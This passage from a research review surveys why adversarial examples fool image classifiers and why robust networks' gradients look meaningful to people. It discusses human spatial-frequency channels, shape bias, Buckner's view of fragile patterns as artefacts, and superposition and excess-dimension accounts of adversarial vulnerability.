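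To check this, they estimated the surface around CIFAR-10 images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They found three stages as they strengthened robust training:

- With weak robust training, networks were accurate but still more sensitive to movement away from the surface than along it.
- At intermediate strength, sensitivity to movement away from the surface fell while accuracy stayed high, and the gradients received their best alignment scores.
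- With excessive robust training, networks also stopped responding to changes along the surface, and both accuracy and alignment fell.

In another experiment, the researchers added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. Both a standard network and a robust one were less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, but the difference was much larger for the robust network. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

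The account seems to conflict with the fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. If a standard network's gradients point away from realistic images, they should contain little that occurs in real photographs. Yet networks that learned from perturbations following those gradients could classify real photographs. The conflict may come from how researchers estimate the surface, because an autoencoder keeps the largest variations and may discard a faint pattern even if that pattern predicts the class well.

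The two-dimensional example shows how this could happen. The simplest autoencoder, limited to one number per input, would keep a direction within 9 degrees of the wide coordinate and treat the rest as movement away from the surface. A classifier using only that number would be right about 85% of the time, compared with 99.9% for one using both coordinates. The discarded direction would look like an error in the data, although it supplies most of the information the best classifier uses.

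Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) prove a result in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that suggests a simpler reason why some gradients look like pictures. The result applies to classifiers whose training examples are too few, or too unrelated, to trace out a surface. When the size of the gradient and a constant term in the score are limited, the classifier that best fits the training data has gradients at each training image that are multiples of that image. This classifier is also the most robust to small changes to the training images. The reasoning is similar to template matching, where the template of a given length that responds most strongly to an image is the image itself.

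If robust networks come close to this ideal, their gradient at a photograph of a dog will look like the dog, whether or not they have learned anything like a person's concept of a dog. Walker and colleagues found that larger networks came closer to the ideal on CIFAR-10, while training with more varied copies of MNIST digits moved a network away from it. But the theorem doesn't explain how following a robust network's gradient can turn a photograph of a dog into a recognisable bird. If the gradient for "bird" were only a multiple of the dog photograph, following it would at first change the photograph's brightness and contrast without adding a beak.

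### How researchers measure alignment

Tsipras and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues, and Ganz and colleagues all judged alignment by looking at the pictures. This is enough to establish a large difference, such as between static and a recognisable bird, but it is less reliable for deciding which of two robust models is better aligned, particularly when the judges know which class they are supposed to see. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of robustness research, noted that claims about alignment with people rested mostly on such pictures and called for formal tests with human subjects.

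An early attempt to score gradients numerically used another classifier. *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that pictures of its model's gradients could be classified with 88.79% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. This shows that the gradients contain information about the class, but not that people can see it. For example, a network learned the classes from the control set that Ilyas and colleagues made with a standard model, although the pictures in it looked mostly like unrelated photographs.

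Srinivas and colleagues measured how closely a gradient resembled one estimated by a diffusion model. They compared the two with LPIPS, a similarity score based on the responses of AlexNet, which earlier research had found to match human judgements well. The score makes it possible to compare many models and to find the intermediate strength at which alignment peaks. It has several limitations:

- The human judgements that support LPIPS concern similarity between images, and may not apply to pictures of gradients.
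- AlexNet is a standard network, so it may respond to patterns that people miss.
- Ganz and colleagues point out that countless different changes could make an image look more like a given class. A gradient may therefore be meaningful to people and still differ from the one used for comparison.

Human ratings would measure more directly whether gradients look meaningful to people. Viewers could see a gradient, or an image altered along it, and choose the class it suggests from several labels. The options should include competing labels as well as random ones, because Dujmović and colleagues' experiments showed how much the alternatives affect agreement. The test would also need to separate how natural a picture looks from whether people can name its class. In later experiments, people viewed images made with robust models, and the images could change what they reported seeing.

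Some researchers already use robust models to measure similarity between images. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain a classifier's decision by showing the smallest meaningful change that would alter it. An adversarial perturbation is also a small change that alters the label, so the distance measure used in a search largely determines which of the two it finds.

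Zaher and colleagues measure a change to an image by how much it alters the responses in several layers of a robust model. Their method starts with a path of generated images from the original to an example of the target class. It adjusts the path so that these responses change as smoothly as possible, then moves the endpoint closer to the original while keeping the target label. On three image datasets, they report better results than earlier methods, some of which produced adversarial images instead of explanations.

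This suggests that distances based on a robust model are harder to exploit than distances based on pixels or a standard model. It is weaker evidence that these distances match human judgements of similarity, an assumption the method takes largely from earlier work on robust models. An image generator also produces every picture on the path, which may partly explain why the pictures look natural.

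### Cues people lack, or large and smooth patterns?

The limit on pixel changes in adversarial training is only loosely related to visibility, so the training doesn't necessarily remove the patterns people can't see and leave those they can. It can discourage a model from using faint stripes that people notice and still allow it to use a bar code they can't read.

Robust models' greater reliance on large, smooth patterns could explain much of the difference between their gradients and those of standard models. Goh found that fine patterns were less robust than coarse ones, so robust training should reduce the weight of fine detail. This would make a gradient smoother and more natural-looking even if people could see all the detail that training removed. Randomised smoothing has a similar effect because it averages the gradients at many noisy copies of an image, which cancels whatever changes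 from copy to copy. Kaur and colleagues' finding that more noise produces larger, more coherent objects fits this explanation.

The noisy look of a standard gradient doesn't prove that its patterns are invisible in photographs either. In the Gaussian model, the gradient divides the difference between the classes by the variance, which greatly enlarges any coordinate that varies little. The same calculation on photographs would exaggerate fine detail relative to broad shapes, so the gradient could look like static even if the classes also differed in ways that people could see.

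Smoothness alone cannot fully explain why these gradients look meaningful, because a blurred pattern does not necessarily look like a bird. Engstrom and colleagues recovered recognisable pictures even of classes missing from the training set, so robust networks must have kept information about shapes and parts that people also recognise. Srinivas and colleagues' results show that this is true only up to a point, because too much robust training also makes networks stop responding to differences that separate the classes.

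These findings concern the patterns that robust training keeps, and they don't show whether people could see the ones it removes. To find out how much smoothness contributes, researchers could blur a standard network's gradients until they contained no more fine detail than a robust network's, then ask people to name the class in each. If people did equally well with both, the robust network's advantage would come mainly from suppressing fine detail. If they did better with the robust gradients, those gradients would also contain information about the shape or arrangement of objects that the standard ones lack.

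## Too faint to see, or seen and not used? (2019–2022)

The patterns that robust training removes may be too faint for people to see, depending on their eyesight and the screen. Alternatively, people may see the patterns but still categorise the object by something else, such as its shape.

### The acuity argument

Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that the faintest perturbations reveal little about how people categorise objects. A network receives exact pixel values from a file, while a person views a screen through an eye with limited sharpness and sensitivity to contrast. If the eye doesn't register the perturbation, the brain areas that recognise objects can't respond to it.

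In some versions of the perturbed panda, the change is too small to alter any pixel on a monitor, so the screen shows the same picture either way. Knowing what gibbons look like wouldn't help anyone see one there. Firestone developed the point in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a person or machine knows, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. For example, someone who can't read a sign from across the street may still know how to read.

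The argument removes one piece of evidence that people and networks categorise differently, but it doesn't show that they categorise alike.

Dujmović and colleagues doubted that acuity was the main explanation. They pointed out that a single algorithm had produced some fooling images that people could match to the network's label and others that they could not. They saw no reason why networks should exploit invisible patterns only in the second group. They also cited plainly visible attacks, such as changing an image's colours or an object's pose. They argued that networks often use features that people "can see but ignore".

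Their first point is weaker than it looks, because a network might respond to invisible detail in every fooling image even if only some of the images also contain a visible hint of the class. People would then succeed with some images and fail with others. The changes of colour and pose are better counterexamples because everyone can see them, but they show only that a network's label depends on something people disregard. It need not be a useful clue to the class, since an unusual pose may just be missing from the training photographs.

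The two sides were also partly discussing different images. Zhou and Firestone applied the acuity argument to faint changes in photographs, while Dujmović and colleagues worked with fooling images, most of which have strong contrast.

### Spatial frequency and contrast

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit into a given distance. A pattern with two cycles per image has two broad light bands and two broad dark ones. Fur and grain involve high frequencies. An octave is a doubling of frequency, for example from 7 to 14 cycles.

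Whether people can see a pattern depends on its spatial frequency and contrast. They detect stripes most easily at a few cycles per degree of the visual field, and need more contrast for finer or coarser ones. Beyond about 50 cycles per degree, even black and white stripes merge into grey.

An image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles across, because each cycle needs a light pixel and a dark one. If the image fills 10 degrees of the visual field, its finest pattern has about 11 cycles per degree, which people can resolve if the contrast is high enough. A perturbation is therefore rarely too fine to see. People miss it mainly because its contrast is low, and the detail in the photograph makes a faint pattern even harder to notice.

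One way to test the acuity argument is to strengthen the perturbation until people can see it. If acuity was the only obstacle, they should then recognise the target class. At ε = 32, Elsayed and colleagues' viewers leaned towards the target after a brief glimpse, but on longer viewing most of the images still clearly showed the original class. Making the perturbation visible is therefore not enough to make people categorise the images as the network does.

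### Where the adversarial signal lies

*High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that adversarial perturbations generally have most of their power at high spatial frequencies. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that the frequencies where they have most of their power depend on the dataset. Image size alone gives some reason to expect this. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide and can't contain more than 16 cycles across, so its finest detail would be fairly coarse in an ImageNet photograph.

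Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, split each successful perturbation against ImageNet networks into wave patterns and calculated the share of the total power in each frequency band. The share was low for the coarsest patterns and rose towards the finer ones. The profile was much the same when they changed the size of the perturbation or the method of attack.

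Such a profile shows where an attacker can change the label with the smallest perturbation, which may not be where a network gets most of its information about ordinary photographs. Goh had found fine patterns less robust than coarse ones, so an efficient attack would concentrate on the fine patterns even if a network used both.

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Lieber and others showing that people use higher frequencies when they tell patches of texture apart. People may therefore see fine detail well enough but not use it to name an object.

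### Which frequencies people need

Subramanian and colleagues compared people with networks by masking different frequencies with noise. They took 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 familiar classes, such as bear, bicycle and oven, converted them to grey and reduced their contrast to 20%. They then added random noise one octave wide, in one of seven bands from coarse to fine and at one of four strengths. Fourteen people classified the images without a time limit, and 76 networks did the same task.

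Noise should do the most harm where it covers information the viewer needs, so the researchers estimated how strong the noise in each band had to be to reduce accuracy to 50%. They fitted a curve to the results and called it the viewer's channel.

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, centred at roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained network. Noise much coarser or finer than the human channel therefore reduced the networks' accuracy at strengths that left people's largely intact. People resisted the coarse noise even though they could see it as light and dark blotches across the picture.

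This is good evidence that people can recognise objects without the coarsest information in a photograph, but it is less certain that networks need it. A network may fail on blotchy pictures because its training included none, even if it doesn't use coarse patterns to recognise ordinary objects.

Stronger adversarial training made networks resist perturbations better but generally widened the channel, leaving them sensitive to noise in more of the bands where noise hardly affects people. Robust training may replace some fragile cues with coarse ones that people see but don't use. Despite the widening, Subramanian and colleagues suggested that networks with narrower, more human-like channels might be more robust.

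Shao and colleagues tested that suggestion using networks that earlier research had trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, which made them harder to fool. Across these networks and several controls, the more of a perturbation's power lay between 28 and 56 cycles per image, the more robust the network was. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. It was also high below 3.5 cycles, at 0.87, but it was −0.81 for the finest band they compared, from 56 to 112 cycles.

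They then trained new networks to favour a chosen band. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they left that band intact and scrambled the phases of the other frequencies. Scrambling shifts the waves so that they no longer line up to form edges or parts, but keeps their strength. The results did not follow the correlations:

- Networks trained to favour 28 to 56 cycles became less robust than ordinary ones, and stronger training made them worse.
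- Networks trained to favour coarse patterns became at best slightly more robust. They gained less than the networks trained on brain activity, although their use of frequencies had changed far more.
- Favouring both bands together also left networks less robust than ordinary ones.

Shao and colleagues concluded that the preference for certain frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations. Training on a frequency band directs a network to those frequencies but doesn't teach it which features to use within them. The result also counts against the idea that networks are fragile mainly because they use detail too fine for people to see. If that were so, training on coarse patterns should have helped much more. The test isn't decisive, because at least half of the training images kept all their fine detail, which the networks could still use.

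### A revised human channel

*An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026) gives the width of the human channel as 1.5 octaves, which differs from the 2023 figures. The difference may come from the method of averaging. The supplement to the 2023 paper reports 1.00 octave for a curve fitted to everyone's averaged data, but a mean of 1.43 octaves for curves fitted to each person separately. At 1.5 octaves, the human channel is still narrower than that of any network tested, but the narrowest network's channel is only about one and a half times as wide.

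A demonstration in the 2026 paper moves the estimated centre of the human channel further, to about 14 cycles per image, well below the earlier 28 to 56. A channel 1.5 octaves wide around 14 would run from about 8 to 24 cycles. If that range applies to the images Shao and colleagues used, they targeted frequencies just above it when they tried to give networks a human channel, and the suggestion about narrow channels remains largely untested. The centre may also shift with a picture's apparent size. Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues note in *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes* that people reading larger letters rely on more cycles per letter.

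In the 2026 paper, Subramanian and colleagues also recorded brain activity with fMRI while people viewed photographs covered with noise. Noise alone produced a response over a range of about 2 octaves in the first area of the visual cortex and 5 octaves in later areas in the temporal lobe. They then tried to identify from the activity which scene a person was viewing. Only noise within a band of about 2 octaves interfered with this, in both early and late areas.

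The later areas therefore respond to many frequencies that have little effect on whether people recognize a scene. The eye must pick up these frequencies for the brain to respond to them, so limited acuity can't explain why people don't use them. However, a response in the brain doesn't prove that a person notices the pattern.

### Visible cues that people leave out

Texture is a more familiar example. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The shape bias is the share of these pictures that a viewer classifies by shape. Subramanian and colleagues report a shape bias of 0.99 for people and between 0.1 and 0.2 for most of the 76 networks they tested.

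Elephant skin is easy to see and is normally good evidence of an elephant, but people disregard it when the outline shows a cat. This is one of the clearest examples of a visible cue that goes unused. The pictures put texture and shape in conflict, so even someone who always follows shape in them may use texture when the shape is hidden or ambiguous.

The preference for texture also varies between neural networks. Subramanian and colleagues found a much stronger shape bias in vision transformers and in convolutional networks trained on a very large scale, though it was still below the human score. Networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias, and the channel's width, centre and noise sensitivity together accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias. Among adversarially trained networks, the same three properties accounted for 66% of the variation in accuracy under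 attack, but wider channels went with greater robustness. A network can therefore become more human-like on one measure and less so on the other.

Dujmović and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which Malhotra and others (2020) added a single pixel to CIFAR-10 images to indicate the class. No person would think of using such a cue, but networks trained on these images classified them by the pixel and ignored everything else. Although the researchers planted the pixel, and ordinary photographs may not contain such cues, the experiment shows how readily standard training can discard shape when something simpler predicts the label.

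In *Feature Blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022), people learning to sort unfamiliar objects into categories concentrated on shape and overlooked many other features, even ones that predicted the category better. A cue can therefore be visible and useful without people learning to use it. This is explained by a habit of attending to shape rather than by limited acuity. The habit makes sense outside the laboratory, where an object's shape usually stays the same while its colour and surface appearance change with the light.

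### Buckner on artefacts

Most of the debate had asked whether a network's fragile patterns were signal or noise. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) suggested that they might instead be artefacts, which are regular and often predictive but partly produced by the equipment or the observer. He accepted, based on Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, that many of the patterns predict labels on new photographs and so can't be noise.

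A lens flare in a photograph is one example. It shows where a light source is and how bright it is, but its shape also depends on the lens. Buckner gives another example from when he lived in Germany. Cycling through a certain forest in bright sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine, and he had none anywhere else in the country. The jagged pattern in his vision perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

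His third example is the Gibbs phenomenon, from mathematics. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps from one value to another, but it overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, and no finite number removes it. The overshoot helps locate the jump but is a poor guide to the signal's value there. Buckner thought that the interaction between a deep network and the data it processes might produce useful artefacts in a similar way.

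He also warned against calling a pattern an artefact just because people can't perceive it. Many animals have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, so a bird may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to most people. Those contrasts are real and may explain why a mating display works. A network might likewise detect something real that human vision misses.

Buckner asked whether a predictive pattern inaccessible to people counts as knowledge or error, and saw this as a version of a puzzle posed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Every green emerald found before that time fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", yet only the first seems a sensible prediction. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had made people notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner pointed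 out that this is a practical reason to trust the similarities people notice, but it leaves open whether the ones they miss could predict the future just as well.

Science may already depend on such patterns. Buckner speculates that AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, may rely on complex patterns spread across the whole molecule that people can't grasp. In a protein-folding competition, it beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 proteins.

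He proposed three ways to separate artefacts from real features. Researchers could classify the patterns and trace which design choices produce each kind. They could check whether very different methods find the same pattern. They could also intervene, since changing a real feature should change other things in the world. By contrast, migraine medicine would remove the jagged pattern but leave the forest unchanged.

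The fragile patterns partly pass the second test. Networks of different designs learn them from the same photographs, but perturbations transferred poorly to networks that had learned without labels. The third test is harder to apply to photographs, because editing the pattern in a picture, or even the dog's ears, doesn't change the dog itself. A better experiment would change the scene or the camera. The pattern would be an artefact of the camera if it disappeared whenever someone used a different lens, and a feature of the dog if it changed when someone clipped the dog's coat.

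Buckner, like Ilyas and colleagues in their abstract, calls non-robust features incomprehensible to people. His question applies only to the features that people can't make sense of even once they can see them.

### Three kinds of cue

The evidence suggests three groups, depending on where a cue drops out between the image and a person's answer.

| Kind of cue | What happens to it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
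| Below threshold | The screen or the eye does not pass it on | The panda's perturbation when it is too small to change a pixel on the monitor |
| Visible but unused | People can see it, but it does not affect what they call the object | An elephant's texture on a cat's shape; coarse patterns outside the human channel; predictive features that people overlook while learning |
| Visible and used | It sways people's answers or helps them choose | The ε = 32 perturbations seen for a fraction of a second; colours and shapes that help people guess a network's label |

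A cue can move between groups when the viewing conditions or the task change. Fine detail that people don't need for naming an animal becomes useful when they compare two fabrics. Patches and stickers usually fall into the second group when people name the main object, but some move into the third when people guess the machine's answer. Dujmović and colleagues' static images, which people matched at chance, are harder to place because the patterns may have been too fine to see, or visible but meaningless. Showing them enlarged would help to decide which.

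Ordinary photographs with a perturbation of a few intensity levels per pixel are the most important uncertain case. Most people don't notice the change, but it may still be above the perceptual threshold, because a pattern can influence a choice without the viewer being aware of it. A better test is to ask people to choose between two such images and check whether their choices favour the target class.

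## How networks come to rely on such features (2021–2026)

Ilyas and colleagues showed that fragile patterns help networks classify photographs, but did not identify the patterns. A fragile pattern might be a small piece of something people can see, such as the texture of a dog's nose. If so, people should be able to make some sense of an enlarged perturbation. But a perturbation might also change the label because of how the network stores information, and then people might find nothing of the target class in it.

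### Fragments of visible patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, describe three types of feature that a network could learn:

- Type A features are robust and respond to patterns that people recognise, such as the shape of a whole dog.
- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small parts of those same patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. A part can predict the class well and still be easy for an attacker to erase or imitate.
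- Type C features are non-robust and respond to artefacts of the image collection that have nothing to do with the robust patterns.

Springer and colleagues call Type B features "entangled" with robust ones. To test whether networks learn these features, they combined two of Ilyas and colleagues' methods. They trained networks on perturbed images with random or fixed target labels, so the networks had to learn non-robust features. They then tested these networks on photographs filtered through a robust model, which should contain only robust features. The filter would remove everything the networks could use if they had learned only artefacts, but it should preserve any parts of visible patterns they had learned.

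In the table, ε is the ℓ2 limit used to train the robust model that filtered the photographs. ImageNet-9 is a set of small ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes. Chance accuracy is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 11.1% for ImageNet-9.

| Images and training labels | Unfiltered photographs | Filtered, ε = 1/16 | Filtered, ε = 1/4 | Filtered, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random targets | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 21.4% |
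| CIFAR-10, fixed targets | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random targets | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, fixed targets | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 23.7% |

Fixed targets again give the stronger test, because robust features should then lower accuracy to below chance. On ImageNet-9, accuracy was still about twice the chance level. On CIFAR-10 it was only 1 to 3 points above chance, although this understates what the fragments contribute because the reversed robust features lower accuracy.

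The conclusion depends on how well the filter works. Altering a picture to match a robust model's internal values may also add fragile patterns, and Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on filtered pictures learn fragile features again. Entanglement could explain this result if, for example, a dog's nose cannot be drawn without its texture. Another possible explanation is that the filter let some unrelated artefacts through.

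### Why slightly robust networks make better attacks

Two networks may learn to recognize a dog from different fragments of it, so Springer and colleagues expected networks to agree more about robust features than about fragile ones. They made test pictures from one network's features and had a separately trained standard network classify them. It correctly classified 58.3% of the pictures made with another standard network, 79.9% of those made with a network trained at ε = 1/16, and 56.3% of those made with one trained at ε = 1.

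The transfer of perturbations between networks showed a similar peak. When Springer and colleagues attacked a standard network, the target label mostly did not transfer, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. When they attacked a network trained at ε of about 1/16, standard networks of other designs gave the target label far more often. This advantage disappeared as the attacked network became more robust. Attacks that aimed only for some wrong label improved slightly.

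This is a tiny amount of robustness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1/16 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about 0.3 on the usual 0–255 scale. Springer and colleagues suggest that training for even this little robustness makes a network's features more like those of other networks. They speculate that as networks become more robust, pictures made with them keep the fragments but gradually lose the artefacts, which would lower a standard network's accuracy on these pictures.

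Springer and colleagues conclude that non-robust features may look meaningless only because researchers usually view them through gradients and perturbations. The features themselves may respond to things people see. This fits Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that perturbations that transfer well tend to resemble their targets, but Springer and colleagues did not show their images to viewers.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

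Another explanation starts with how a network represents what it detects. In this research, a "feature" is a property of the input, such as a dog's snout, that the network represents as a direction in the space of its internal values. Features whose directions are at right angles do not affect each other. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

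In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, in which the presence of one feature registers in the network as a slight presence or absence of others. Interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together, but an attacker can combine them deliberately.

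Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example with three classes in two dimensions. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, their directions are

cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), truck = (0.71, −0.71)

The truck direction points partly towards "cat" and partly away from "dog". The network multiplies each class's direction by the evidence for that class and adds up the results. A class's score is the length of this total along that class's direction.

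Suppose a picture contains 0.6 units of evidence for a dog, 0.5 for a cat and none for a truck. The total is (0.5, 0.6), so "dog" scores highest, with 0.6 against 0.5 for "cat". Adding 0.1 units of truck evidence moves the total to (0.57, 0.53). The scores become 0.57 for "cat", 0.53 for "dog" and 0.03 for "truck", so the network classifies the picture as a cat. This happens even though the perturbation contains no cat evidence and the picture still contains more evidence for a dog than for anything else. With three dimensions and no overlap, the scores would have been 0.5 for "cat", 0.6 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck", and the classification would still have been "dog".

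An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation would not use truck evidence alone. Stevinson and colleagues prove that the most efficient attack changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

vᵢ · (v_target − v_source)

where the v's are the class directions. For the dog picture, this means adding 1 part cat and 1.41 parts truck and removing 1 part dog. Truck evidence makes up half of the perturbation's squared length.

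The target's share of the perturbation shrinks as the network stores more features in the same space. If a network stores ten features for every dimension, spaces them evenly and keeps "cat" and "dog" nearly at right angles, cat evidence makes up only about 5% of the perturbation's squared length. Most of the perturbation consists of small amounts of many unrelated patterns, whose effects add up as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

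The arrangement of the features matters as well as how crowded they are. If the truck direction were (0.71, 0.71), halfway between cat and dog, truck evidence would raise both scores equally and the attack would not use it. A perturbation should therefore transfer only between networks that arrange their features similarly.

### Tests in small networks

In small networks, researchers can know every feature and measure the overlaps exactly. Elhage and colleagues tested networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability to perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More data would not necessarily help, because superposition can be the best strategy even with unlimited data. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required perturbations 80% as large as the input. Elhage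 and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of this applies to real models.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a stronger attack. They varied how often the features were present, which changes how much superposition a network uses. Networks with more superposition were again more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. They then adversarially trained the same kind of network. The robust networks used less superposition, and their average interference was about half that of standard ones. In these models, changing either superposition or robustness therefore changed the other.

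Stevinson and colleagues studied a classification task in which the correct class is defined as the one with the most evidence, so they could check whether a perturbation had changed the correct class. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, they found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. With five dimensions, accuracy under attack was 87.2% for two classes per dimension and 33.5% for four.

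They also tested the explanation of transfer by changing which kinds of evidence tend to occur together in the training data:

| Training data | Perturbations that transfer |
|---|---|
| Evidence for each class occurs independently | 5% |
| Classes occur in pairs | 33% |
| One cyclical pattern links all the classes | 98% |

When correlations were stronger, the networks had fewer good ways to arrange the classes, so networks with different starting weights ended up with nearly the same arrangement. This is the most informative of their results on small networks. They also report that perturbations found by following the gradient closely matched their formula, but in a linear network the formula is the gradient, so a close match was almost guaranteed.

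### Tests in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues tested the account on photographs by placing a narrow layer just before the class scores of several image networks. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the layer had between two and ten dimensions. They then checked whether attacks changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target as predicted from the overlaps. In one case, a perturbation that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". In a vision transformer, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten.

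The correlation is high partly because all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so an attack can't move one score without moving most of the others in a fixed pattern. The correlation shows that overlap affects an attack's side effects, but not that the attack would fail without overlap.

Another of their results suggests that it would not fail. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 2 steps out of 255, the transformer's accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, although the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the narrow layer does not cause fragility simply by reducing the network's capacity. But the figures also imply that overlap between classes in the final layer explains little of this network's fragility. Overlap between features in earlier layers could still be responsible,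 and their experiments do not measure it. They claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, and expect its importance to vary between networks.

Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition throughout a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Nobody knows the full list of features in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's internal values from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders worked better on more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but a plausible one is that a robust network that ignores fine detail may have simpler internal values, which would be easier to reconstruct however the network arranges them.

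They also found that attacks can activate more dictionary entries. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 on average, and an image perturbed in many small steps activated 351. Interference should produce this increase, although a dictionary learned from ordinary images might also need more entries to describe any unfamiliar activity. A perturbation made in a single step activated only 128. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network robust.

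### Classes that fill the space of images

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at everything that a network accepts as a member of a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for class c as

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

or all the possible images, including static, that the network labels c with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random pixels and follow the gradient until confidence passes 90%.

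They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their main directions:

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in a third, the ratio is 2² / 2 = 2. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become more alike as the dimension rises. In high dimensions this measure needs an enormous number of samples, so it gives only a lower bound.

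CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values. The participation ratio was about 10 for the photographs in a class and about 3,060 for the images that a standard network confidently assigned to that class. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 80%, the figures were about 20 and more than 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP gave similar results, even when the caption was a string of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that the mismatch explains adversarial examples. If the images a network accepts as cats extend in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog must lie close to some of them. In a simplified model where the accepted images form an ellipsoid, each extra dimension reduces the expected squared distance from a random point by about one sixth.

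Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower dimensions, and random static had to be changed more to become an image they accepted. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. Their samples were recognisable only for a few classes with the lowest ratios, such as a deer at 80 and a dog at 133. In a network with 43.2% accuracy under attack, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and none of the samples looked like its class.

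The correlation may partly result from how the samples are made. Every sample starts as static, which varies in almost all directions. If a faint change is enough to fool a standard network, the sample remains mostly static and its ratio stays near the maximum. A robust network requires a larger change, so its samples share more structure and the ratio falls. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how easily a network is fooled, and the study does not test whether lowering it would make a network robust.

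The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues compare all the images a network classifies as cats with photographs alone. People also recognise cats in drawings and under heavy noise, so the full set of images they would accept as cats must be far more varied than the photographs, though it presumably excludes the static that a network classifies as a cat.

### What people should see in a perturbation

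These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions about what a viewer would find in an enlarged perturbation.

| Explanation | Content of a perturbation towards "cat" | What people should see |
|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | Faint or partial cat patterns | Hints of a cat |
| Superposition | Small amounts of many patterns, mostly unrelated to cats | Noise, or hints of another class |
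| Excess dimension | Almost any small change that reaches the accepted images | Noise |

Elsayed and colleagues found that people shown perturbed images of aeroplanes leaned towards the target class, which favours entanglement. Viewers would have no reason to lean that way if the perturbations were unrelated patterns that worked only through overlaps inside a network. However, Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks at once, which probably excluded patterns that depended on one network's internal arrangement.

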